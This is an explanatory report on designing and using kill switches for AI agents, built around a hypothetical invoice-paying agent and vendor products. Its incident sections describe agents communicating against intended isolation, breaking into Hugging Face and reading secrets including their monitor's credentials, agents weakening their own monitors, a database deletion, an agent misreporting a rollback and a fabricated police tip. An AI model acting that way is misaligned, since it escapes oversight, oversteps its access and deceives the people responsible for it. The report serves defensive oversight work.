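Engineers dealt with a similar problem long before AI agents existed. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

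Cutting a machine's power immediately can be more dangerous than using that power to stop it. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning for some time without power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. A machine that is holding up a load may drop it when the power is cut. An immediate cut is best when the machine comes to rest harmlessly by itself, or when the controls that would slow it down can't be trusted.

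An agent's access corresponds to a machine's power. Ending the invoice agent's process and blocking its access at the same time is like cutting the power immediately. Letting the current payment finish before blocking access is like a controlled stop. Pausing the agent while its credentials remain valid is like stopping a machine but leaving its power on. The standard doesn't accept this as an emergency stop because the machine could still move, and a paused agent could likewise still use its access. A pause is therefore suitable for a quick check of an odd invoice, but not when the agent may be under a fraudster's control.

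Unlike a machine's brakes, which usually still work when someone presses the button, the part of an agent that would wind down its work may be the part that has gone wrong. Ordinary software such as the payment system, rather than the agent, should therefore finish or cancel the current payment. If it hasn't done so by a set deadline, say 30 seconds, the gateway should block everything and leave the rest to people.

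### A payment caught halfway

Suppose the agent has submitted a payment of €1,850 and the payment system has approved it. The manager presses the kill switch before the money reaches the supplier. What should happen next depends on how far the payment has got.

| When the stop takes effect | Where the money is | What the payment system or a clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order goes to the bank | In the company's account | Holds the order |
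| After the order goes out, but before the bank replies | Unknown | Asks the bank for the status of that order |
| After the bank accepts the order, but before settlement | Still on its way | Asks the bank to cancel, if the payment looks wrong |
| After settlement | In the supplier's account | Asks for a refund or deducts the amount from the next bill |

The most awkward case is a stop that cuts off the bank's reply. The company's records then show an approved payment without a confirmation, so someone clearing up later may assume that it failed and send it again. If the bank had already paid, the stop will have led to a duplicate payment. To prevent this, the payment system should give each order a unique reference before sending it and save that reference somewhere that survives the stop. Any retry should reuse the reference so that the bank can recognise the repeat.

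The time available to cancel a transfer varies a lot. An instant euro transfer normally arrives within about ten seconds, so nobody at the company will stop it in time. An ordinary transfer can take until the next working day.

Once the payment has settled, the company can only make up for it with a new transaction, which engineers call a compensating action. A refund of €1,850 restores the balance, but the records show two transfers and the supplier had the money in between. An honest supplier will probably agree to the refund but a fraudster won't, so compensation can't replace limits on what the agent may pay.

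Stopping a payment partway through can also leave the company's records wrong. Suppose the payment system marks the purchase order as paid, sends the bank order and then emails the supplier. If the stop arrives between the first two steps, the records will show a payment that never happened. The compensating action is to mark the purchase order as unpaid again. If the email had already been sent, the system would compensate for the steps in reverse order, starting with a correction to the supplier.

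The agent can't do the clean-up, because the stop has removed its access. A separate program or a clerk needs to do it, with credentials that the kill switch doesn't revoke. If the agent and the clean-up program share an account, revoking the agent's access also prevents the clean-up.

For an ordinary fault, it's usually better to let a payment finish if the bank already has the order. The agent's limit caps the cost to the company at €5,000, and the records stay consistent. If the manager suspects fraud, the company should try to cancel the payment.

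### What a good kill switch needs

An agent must not be able to turn off its own kill switch. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this worry about agents that have already broken out of their boundaries to finish a task. Putting the switch in a separate program is not enough, because the agent may be able to edit that program's settings or persuade another agent to do so. The company should check every permission held by the agent, and by the agents it can influence, for a way to disable the switch. Parisel's map of influence between agents would help with this check.

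The switch should also work when the systems the agent uses have failed. Suppose the invoice agent gets stuck in a loop and overloads the identity service with requests. If administrators need that service to log in to the kill switch, they can't stop the agent. They need a separate way to log in, such as an emergency account on the gateway itself, and a network connection that the agent's traffic can't block.

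Shared keys make it hard to stop one agent without stopping others, just as they complicate revocation. JetStream Security's *Stop One Agent. Not Your AI*, a product brief, claims that most large companies run all their agents on a single shared key from the model provider. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, describes a similar problem on platforms where the only way to stop an agent is to shut down the environment it shares with healthy ones. Both companies sell a remedy, but the problem is real. Ideally every run of an agent has its own identity, so that an administrator can stop that run alone.

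Sometimes a company needs to stop many agents at once, for instance if a new model version makes the same mistake in 40 of them. In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all agents and dividing them into small groups that existing cloud controls can manage. Grouping them by model version and by the systems they can change would let the company stop those 40 without affecting the others.

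Once someone has pressed the switch, it should stay on until an authorised person resets it. Emergency-stop buttons on machines work this way, and resetting one allows the machine to start again but doesn't start it. Without this latch, restart software or the morning schedule could quietly undo the stop. The latch also has to survive a reboot, so the gateway should read the list of stopped agents when it starts up, and refuse all agents if it can't.

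The switch's log should show who pressed it, when, and which components confirmed that they had acted. If the gateway confirms at 10:00:02 but the restart software never does, the administrator knows to check the restart software. A single success message would hide the missing confirmation, much as an OAuth server can report success after a request to revoke the wrong token.

Evidence about an agent disappears easily, and investigators may not be able to recreate it. Participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so running the same invoice through the agent again may not reproduce the fault. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six things to collect before the agent's state changes:

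- the prompt and its context
- the tools the agent could use
- a log of its actions
- a record of who delegated what to it
- what it passed on to other systems
- its configuration

Where the company keeps this evidence is just as important. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that agents have weakened their own monitors. He recommends relying on logs written by the receiving systems and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about the rollback. He also complains that the monitoring in the US agencies' practices covers the model, harness, host and network but leaves out identities and tokens. His company sells incident-response services, but he is right that token records matter for the invoice agent, because they show who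 could pay and when.

The last requirement covers an agent whose monitor has gone silent. If the monitor reports only problems, silence could mean either that the agent is healthy or that the monitor is broken. The monitor should therefore send a signal every ten seconds to confirm that it is working, and the gateway should restrict the agent if 30 seconds pass without one. At one payment a minute, at most one payment would get through in that time. The US agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but a deployed agent without a working monitor poses the same problem.

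This is another case of failing closed, so a faulty monitor will interrupt good work. After a missed signal, the gateway at first only needs to restrict the agent to read-only access rather than terminate it, so the agent can keep matching invoices while someone repairs the monitor.

### What current products do

Several companies now sell what they call a kill switch, but they mean different things by the term. Most of the available detail comes from the vendors.

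CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says an administrator can use it to stop a running agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network, with a record of every action. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do". That is an exaggeration, because JetStream Security (2026) had released a kill switch by early August. CrowdStrike's own investment fund is one of JetStream's backers.

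CrowdStrike's launch announcement also shows some important limits. The product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", the computer where the agent runs. SiliconANGLE reported in September that the gateway was still in pre-beta. The block on relaunching covers only the computers an administrator selects, so a copy of the agent could presumably start on another one. The announcement doesn't mention queued jobs or half-finished transactions. Nor does it mention revoking credentials, which CrowdStrike handles in a separate product, Continuous Identity. When CrowdStrike (2026) introduced the wider platform in September, it described finding agents on Windows and macOS, so a company that runs agents on Linux servers should ask whether the platform can find those too.

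JetStream Security (2026) describes a map that links each agent to the models, data and tools it may use. Its kill switch removes one agent's permissions and leaves the others running, which takes seconds according to *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents*. This is close to the containment by permissions that the NIST report calls for, but it depends on the map being complete. The token that PocketOS's agent used would probably not have appeared on such a map, because nobody had meant the agent to have it.

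Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manages agents' identities. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists it among products with some form of master control that can block an agent. A customer should check how long an agent's existing tokens keep working after a block, because there was a delay of up to 24 hours in one test of Microsoft's other application identities.

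Nvidia has gone furthest in separating an agent's controls from the agent itself. Its Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, has two parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs agents in isolated environments and, according to Nvidia, enforces its rules outside the agent's process, where the model's output can't influence them. Sentry runs on a separate processor, BlueField-4. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry inspects an agent's requests and responses, and that Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary.

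That speed could matter because PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for a person to notice and press a button. But as Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* points out, Sentry enforces boundaries that someone has set in advance and is not a universal off switch. It would have helped PocketOS only if a rule had forbidden the deletion, and it would let the invoice agent pay a duplicate bill that the rules allow. The platform is also a reference design for Nvidia's partners to turn into products, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* (2026). Companies without the BlueField-4 hardware can use OpenShell but not Sentry.

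Other products use the term "kill switch" for something much narrower. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that detects triggers that keep starting agents on the same records, sends an alert and can disable the trigger. This helps limit runaway costs and blocks one way a stopped agent could restart. But it would not stop an invoice agent that processes each bill once and pays the wrong supplier.

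Before buying any of these products, a company could go through the seven parts of its own agent and ask the vendor which ones the switch stops, how long each takes to stop, and what happens to a half-finished payment. Even if the answers are good, someone still has to decide when to use the switch. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga says the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, and doing so in time.

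## Deciding when to stop an agent, and who may do it

Even a kill switch that works in seconds does nothing until someone uses it. The time between the start of a fault and the agent's last harmful action has three parts. Detection lasts until a person or a program notices that something may be wrong. Decision lasts until someone orders a stop. Execution lasts until the agent can no longer act, and it includes any time the agent's credentials remain valid after the order.

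Suppose the invoice agent starts misreading invoices at 9:00. At 13:00 a supplier phones about a strange payment. The finance manager spends 20 minutes checking whether the supplier is right, and the tool gateway blocks the agent one minute after she gives the order to stop it.

| Part | Length | Paid out in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 240 minutes | €480,000 |
| Decision | 20 minutes | €40,000 |
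| Execution | 1 minute | €2,000 |

A faster switch would save the company at most €2,000 here, but noticing the fault at 11:00 would save €240,000. The few seconds that JetStream claims for its kill switch cover only execution time. Nvidia's figure, which is in milliseconds, covers all three parts, but only for actions that a rule already forbids.

Deciding to stop an agent can also take time. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour. That is his impression, not a measurement, but an hour's delay in stopping the invoice agent would let €120,000 go out.

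### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had switched some safeguards off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package server using a credential they all shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through that server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

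Most of the dates and times below (in UTC) come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The one for the end of the attack comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's own account.

| Date | What the agents could reach | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | The internet, against OpenAI's intentions | An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around that time |
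| 26–27 June | The package server, as administrators | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The same, until the server failed | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server, with less access | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 8–10 July | The internet again, and 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | OpenAI did not step in |
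| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's live servers, credentials and private code | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off network access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own systems, as administrators | An alarm went off at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |
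| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm came nearly 188 hours later, the decision to stop took another five and a half hours, and responders were still deleting an administrator account at 00:55 the next morning. Detection took more than nine-tenths of that time. The alarm was about what the agents were doing inside OpenAI, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. It ended partly because many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July. METR could not establish why they finished.

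The same dates can also be read as showing that responders detected the problem and someone decided it didn't require a stop. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, a day after the agents became administrators of the package server and two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Responders worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI didn't act until 5 July, and it resumed the evaluations two days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating.

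OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An evaluation that asks agents to attack software will set off security alarms by design, so the signals probably looked like noise to the staff on call. Axios reported them under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident in July, it said only that its security team had discovered the activity internally.

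The delay on 19 July was shorter, but it still gave the agents time to use stolen tokens to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They did this at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alarm. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 19 July, staff would have paused the activity by 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

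According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The first commands ran on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alarms of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

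The times in this account come from the companies themselves. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read a great deal of what the agents wrote, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. The claim that OpenAI's current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach also comes from OpenAI, which made it in hindsight.

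### Incidents that took months to surface

Eight days is short compared with three other delays in 2026 listed in the TechRadar opinion article by Mitiga's chief operating officer. Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that this went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach affecting Services Australia, whose Medicare portal the article names among the victims. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach involving its model Gemini.

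Only the first of these is clearly a detection delay. A company can know about an incident for weeks before it notifies the victim or confirms it publicly, so the other two figures may reflect legal work and investigation more than slow detection. Late notification is still harmful, because a victim that hasn't heard about a breach can't replace its credentials or look for other harm.

In 72 days, the invoice agent would make about 25,000 payments, so it would hardly matter whether its kill switch took one second or ten. A clerk who compared each day's bank statement with orders and deliveries would limit most detection delays to about a day, and this is probably the best investment available. The TechRadar article also advises keeping audit logs for long enough, since a company that deletes them after 60 days could not have investigated a 72-day-old incident.

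### When an alarm justifies a stop

An alarm that catches more faults usually also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding when an alarm justifies a stop:

Stop if *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* is the loss the company avoids by acting now instead of later, and *C* is the cost of stopping.

Suppose software checks the agent's payments in batches of 30, which is half an hour's work. One batch in 1,000 is faulty. The alarm catches 95% of faulty batches and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 batches, that gives:

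| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, so *p* is about 8.7%. There are so many sound batches that 1% of them outnumber the faulty ones by ten to one, which is why *p* is far below the roughly 95% that many people would guess.

If the agent runs for another 30 minutes, it pays out €60,000. Assuming for now that a real fault makes all of those payments wrong and that the company gets nothing back, the expected loss is 8.7% of €60,000, or about €5,200. That justifies a pause costing €500 in staff time and late payments, but not a full shutdown costing €10,000.

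Over a year of 250 working days, the agent processes 4,000 batches and the alarm goes off about 44 times, four of them for a real fault. Pausing every time costs about €22,000 and avoids losses of up to €228,000. Shutting down every time costs about €438,000, so the company would be better off ignoring the alarm.

The company should pause the agent first and investigate the alarm during the pause, unless a clerk can settle the matter in about two and a half minutes. Each minute of investigating without a pause has an expected cost of about €174, so investigating first is cheaper only if it is that quick.

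The investigation changes *p*. Suppose a clerk compares the flagged batch with delivery records, and this check also catches 95% of faulty batches but wrongly suspects 5% of sound ones. If the clerk finds a problem, the probability of a real fault rises to about 64%. Letting the agent resume would then risk about €38,600 over the next half hour, more than the cost of a shutdown. If the clerk finds nothing, the probability drops to 0.5% and the risk to about €300, so the agent can go back to work. This assumes that the clerk and the alarm make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same wrong delivery record, the second check adds very little.

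### How far to trust the calculation

The company can measure how often the alarm is false within a few months, but real faults are rare, so it can only guess how many batches are faulty. That guess matters a lot:

| Faulty batches | Chance that an alarm is real | Expected loss in 30 minutes | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | €565 | A pause, barely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | €5,200 | A pause |
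| 1 in 100 | 49% | €29,400 | A shutdown |

The fault rate also changes over time. It is probably higher the morning after the developer replaces the model, or the week a big supplier changes its invoice format, so the same alarm warrants a stronger response then.

*L* depends on what has gone wrong. If the agent is misreading one invoice in ten, *L* is about €6,000, and the expected loss is roughly the cost of the pause. If a fraudster might be controlling the agent, *L* could reach the hourly limit of €150,000. The expected loss over an hour is then about €13,000, so even an alarm that is probably false justifies a shutdown.

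A more serious problem is that the person deciding may not bear the loss. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed its research, while Hugging Face suffered much of the later damage. A company that counts only its own losses will stop an agent too late, so *L* should include harm to customers, suppliers and strangers. Some of that harm, such as a false tip to the police, is hard to express in euros.

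Expected values can also mislead if a single loss could ruin the company. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing €1 million like a certain loss of €10,000. A firm with €3 million in the bank might accept that, but a firm with €500,000 should not.

People are unlikely to do this calculation well with an angry supplier on the phone, so the company should do it beforehand for each kind of alarm and write down the response. It can then revise those responses as it learns how often each alarm is right. If stopping the agent were less disruptive, weaker evidence would be enough to justify it.

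### Which stops should be automatic

The deletion at PocketOS happened too fast for any on-call staff to stop it. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate said at a conference that staff who investigate alerts by hand may be too slow to prevent data theft, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. His company is developing a kill switch that detects unusual behaviour and quarantines the agent automatically. The article adds that organisations could keep people involved for critical systems, so that false alarms don't cause shutdowns.

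Pillai has a product to sell, but the calculation above supports much the same division. Software should act alone when the harm would arrive before a person could respond, and when the stop is cheap and easy to reverse. A person should decide when the stop could itself do serious harm or when the evidence needs interpreting. For the invoice agent, this might give:

| Signal | What software does at once | What a person decides |
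|---|---|---|
| The agent tries a credential or tool that isn't on its list | Isolates the agent | Whether to shut it down |
| It submits more than three payments in a minute | Pauses it | Whether a backlog explains the speed |
| The batch alarm goes off | Pauses it and calls a clerk | Whether the batch is faulty |
| The model's developer reports a fault in this version | Requires approval for every payment | Whether to return to the old version |
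| A supplier reports a duplicate payment | Calls a clerk | Whether to slow, pause or stop the agent |

A person needs to assess the last signal because suppliers are sometimes wrong or lying. A competitor or a disgruntled supplier could also send strange invoices just to halt the company's payments. When one supplier's invoices look odd, the software should therefore hold that supplier's payments and let the rest continue.

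If a decision is left to a person, the system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it has paged don't respond within a short time. The invented company could similarly pause its agent if no clerk has picked up a supplier's complaint after 30 minutes. An unanswered complaint would then lead to a pause costing €500 instead of an open-ended run of payments.

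### Stopping without a plan

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, had to stop a faulty program and had no prepared way to do it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its 2013 order against the firm. The program was not an AI agent, but it was fast, had valid access to the stock market and was doing something nobody wanted.

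Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a disused function, which a new type of order switched on. The function did not detect when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or around $10 million a minute.

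Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The first came at about 8:01, so staff had nearly an hour and a half when they could have prevented the whole loss.

Once trading started, Knight's technology team tried to find and fix the fault on the live system. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers also contained the old function, so incoming orders now triggered it there too, and the losses grew faster. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate written procedures to guide staff in such an incident.

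Removing the latest change is a reasonable thing to try when software breaks, and it usually helps, so Knight's case is a good argument for separating the stop from the repair. If someone had first blocked all eight servers from sending orders, the team could have made the same wrong guess without losing any more money. Likewise, a clerk who finds the invoice agent misbehaving should pause it before anyone edits its instructions or restores an older model.

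The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives similar advice in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated 30 November 2026. The alert covers attackers' agents, meaning tools such as ARTEX that use language models to automate hacking, but not an organisation's own agents. CISA says these tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and on more targets. It tells organisations to rehearse their response plans, practise preserving evidence quickly, and name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident.

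CISA sets no time limit for containment, but attackers can act within minutes. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. If defenders take an hour to decide to disconnect a system, an attacker moving at that speed can use the credentials for most of that hour.

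Preapproved containment suits an organisation's own agents equally well. Separate Five Eyes guidance on adopting agents, which CISA (2026) released with its partners in May, covers those directly. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the ten October practices, which run from preparation to reporting, but the TechRadar article points out a gap in their definition of an incident. If an attacker's planted text caused an agent's action, the practices count the action as instructed and so exclude it. A company shouldn't copy that distinction into its own stopping rules. An invoice agent that pays a fraudster needs stopping whether or not someone tricked it, which nobody will know in the first few minutes.

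### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

Pausing the agent by mistake costs the invented company €500, while restarting it when it is faulty could cost €60,000 every half hour. Many people should therefore be able to pause the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it.

| Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|
| Pause | Any accounts-payable clerk, or the administrator on call |
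| Full stop | The finance manager or her deputy, or the administrator on call if neither answers within ten minutes |
| Restart after a false alarm | The head of accounts payable or a deputy |
| Restart after a full stop | The head of accounts payable and the manager responsible for the payment system, together |

The last row needs two people because one decides on the agent's access and the other decides whether its work is safe. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also decided to spell out who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. The staff it pages about the most severe alerts can already end an experiment themselves.

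When so many people can pause the agent, a careless or resentful employee could hold up payments. But every pause puts a name in the log and prompts a call to a manager, so abuse would soon be noticed. The more common danger is that people are too reluctant to pause. Even if everyone follows the rule perfectly, about 40 of the 44 pauses in a year will turn out to have been unnecessary. A clerk who is reprimanded for each of them will soon start waiting for proof, and each minute of waiting has an expected cost of €174.

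The company should promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable decision to stop an agent, and judge what was reasonable by what the person knew at the time. It should judge decisions not to stop an agent the same way. If an alarm keeps causing pointless pauses, the company should fix the alarm.

Someone with the authority to stop an agent also has to be reachable at night and at weekends. The invoice agent normally works office hours, but a thief could use its token at any time, and a faulty schedule could start it at 3:00 on a Sunday. If only one person can order a full stop, nobody can order one while that person is on a plane. Each person in the table therefore needs a deputy with a working login, and the two should never be on holiday at the same time.

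Other companies control some of the kill switches. The model's developer can withdraw a version or cancel the invented company's key, but it can't block the agent's access to the payment system. The invented company can block that access, but if a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, only the vendor can end the process. The vendor also keeps the detailed record of what the agent did, as the TechRadar article notes, while the customer has the logs of its own systems.

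The contract should therefore state what each side may switch off, how quickly, and whether it has to ask first. A vendor that discovers a dangerous fault should be free to stop the agent immediately, provided it tells the customer at once. Otherwise, a clerk who finds 30 payments missing may send them again. The customer needs a phone number that someone answers at night, a deadline for the vendor to hand over its logs, and a promise that the vendor will report incidents within a day or so.

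Hugging Face had no such arrangement for the agents that attacked it, and could hardly have had one. It could cut off its network and replace its credentials, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and OpenAI did not know the agents were responsible for the attack. The two companies were in touch by 17 July, when OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. It took them until 20 July to compare the stolen credentials and find that they matched.

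## Keeping work going when an agent is stopped

After a year with the invoice agent, the hypothetical company has moved most of the clerks who used to pay invoices to other jobs. One morning the batch alarm goes off. The finance manager knows that stopping the agent will hold up €120,000 of payments an hour, and that nobody is free to make them by hand. She will probably let the agent keep paying while she waits for more evidence.

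Under the stopping rule, a more expensive stop needs stronger evidence, so a company that depends heavily on an agent will tend to stop it late. A good fallback makes stopping less expensive, so the company can stop the agent sooner. If a fallback cut the cost of a full shutdown from €10,000 to €4,000, the batch alarm's expected loss of €5,200 would be enough to justify a full shutdown.

The pressure to get work done also affects how much access an agent starts with. Writing a narrow template might take days, whereas lending the agent a clerk's login takes minutes and rarely blocks a payment. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes security chiefs struggling to keep over-privileged agents from doing unintended harm. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security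 professionals. Only 11% reported blocking a straying agent automatically, while 38% hold the action until someone approves it and 24% only record it. Fear of interrupting useful work is a likely reason so few block automatically, though these figures don't show the cause.

### What depends on the agent

A company has to know what will fail when it stops an agent. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* is about retiring agents, but much of its advice also applies to emergencies. Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity, including what triggers it and which other agents it interacts with. He also recommends mapping who uses it and what its absence would affect. A 60-day audit can miss work that the agent does only at the end of a quarter or a year, so the company should also ask the agent's users.

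The map for the invoice agent would include the suppliers waiting for money, the accountants who use its matches between invoices and orders to close the month, the treasurer who uses its list of approved invoices to forecast cash, and the purchasing department, which relies on the sub-agent that finds delivery records. The owner of each process then decides how long the process can wait and what to do in the meantime.

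| Process | How long it can wait | Fallback | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent payments | Until the end of the day | Clerks pay by hand | The clerks' other work |
| Other payments | Ten working days | They wait | Some early-payment discounts |
| Matching invoices to orders | Two days | Ordinary software matches invoices that arrive as structured data | Matches for scanned invoices |
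| Cash forecast | One day | The treasurer adjusts yesterday's forecast | Some accuracy |
| Finding delivery records | A week | Purchasing staff phone the warehouse | Staff time |

Another model could also take over the reading and matching if the company has already tested it, but this helps only if the old model was the problem.

The payment system should work out which invoices are urgent from their due dates and a short list of suppliers the company can't do without. If suppliers could mark their own invoices as urgent, most would, and so would a fraudster.

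The fallback also has to work after the agent is stopped. If the agent keeps the only list of paid invoices in its memory, the clerks won't know where to start, so that list should be kept in the payment system. Bourgault recommends deactivating an agent without removing it, and archiving its prompts, reference material and guardrails so the company can restore it quickly. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight tells IT Brew that offboarding an agent means cleaning up its artifacts almost as if it had never existed. That may suit an agent that is being retired permanently, but after an emergency stop it would destroy the evidence.

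### How many clerks the fallback needs

A clerk who reads, matches and pays invoices by hand needs about eight minutes for each, or a full day for 60. The agent handles 480 invoices a day, so replacing it completely would take eight clerks. But if only a fifth of those invoices are urgent, two clerks are enough, because they can pay 120 a day and only 96 have to be paid that day.

Two clerks are enough only until the other invoices fall due. Suppose those can wait ten working days. The clerks have time for 24 of them a day, and the backlog grows by 360 a day.

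| Working day of the stop | Invoices that must go out | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 96 a day | 2 |
| 11 | 240 | 4 |
| 12 onwards | 480 a day | 8 |

So the company can get through two weeks with two clerks, but it must use that time to find six more or get another model ready. If half the invoices arrive as structured data that simpler software can match and submit for payment, only 48 urgent ones a day are left, which one clerk can handle.

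Catching up after a stop is slow. The agent's €1 million daily limit allows 500 average-sized payments, 20 more than the daily number of new invoices. After a one-day stop, the agent alone would need 18 working days to clear the 360 waiting invoices. If the two clerks stayed on to help, it would take three days. After a ten-day stop, with 3,600 invoices waiting, the company would need more clerks or a temporarily higher limit, and it should agree on either in advance.

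The clerks must also still know how to do the work. The company probably needs four trained people to have two available on any day, because of holidays and illness. If each spends half a day a month paying invoices by hand, together they process 120 a month. The agent can process the same invoices without submitting payments, so the company can regularly compare the agent's work with a clerk's.

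### Emergency access

Under least privilege, a clerk who moved to payroll six months ago should no longer have permission to pay suppliers, so the fallback plan needs a quick way to restore it. Without one, somebody will share a password or grant a broad role and forget to remove it.

The company can prepare the access in advance and leave it switched off. When the agent stops, the head of accounts payable or a deputy activates it for two named clerks. It lets them pay approved suppliers up to a combined €200,000, slightly more than the €192,000 total for 96 average invoices, and expires at the end of the day. It doesn't let them edit supplier records or restart the agent. The payment system records every use under the clerk's name, and someone who made none of the payments reviews the records the next morning.

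If the identity service is down, a payment system that fails closed will refuse the clerks too, so the company also needs a login that doesn't depend on that service. Two people could each hold half of the password, and an administrator would change it after every use.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Sometimes the decision to stop comes from outside the company. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) attributes the export controls to the Commerce Department. The order took effect immediately and also covered Mythos 5, a more tightly controlled model. Anthropic had no reliable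 way to check every user, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government cited national security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that the company understood the concern to be about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Amazon researchers had used Fable to get information on how to conduct a cyberattack.

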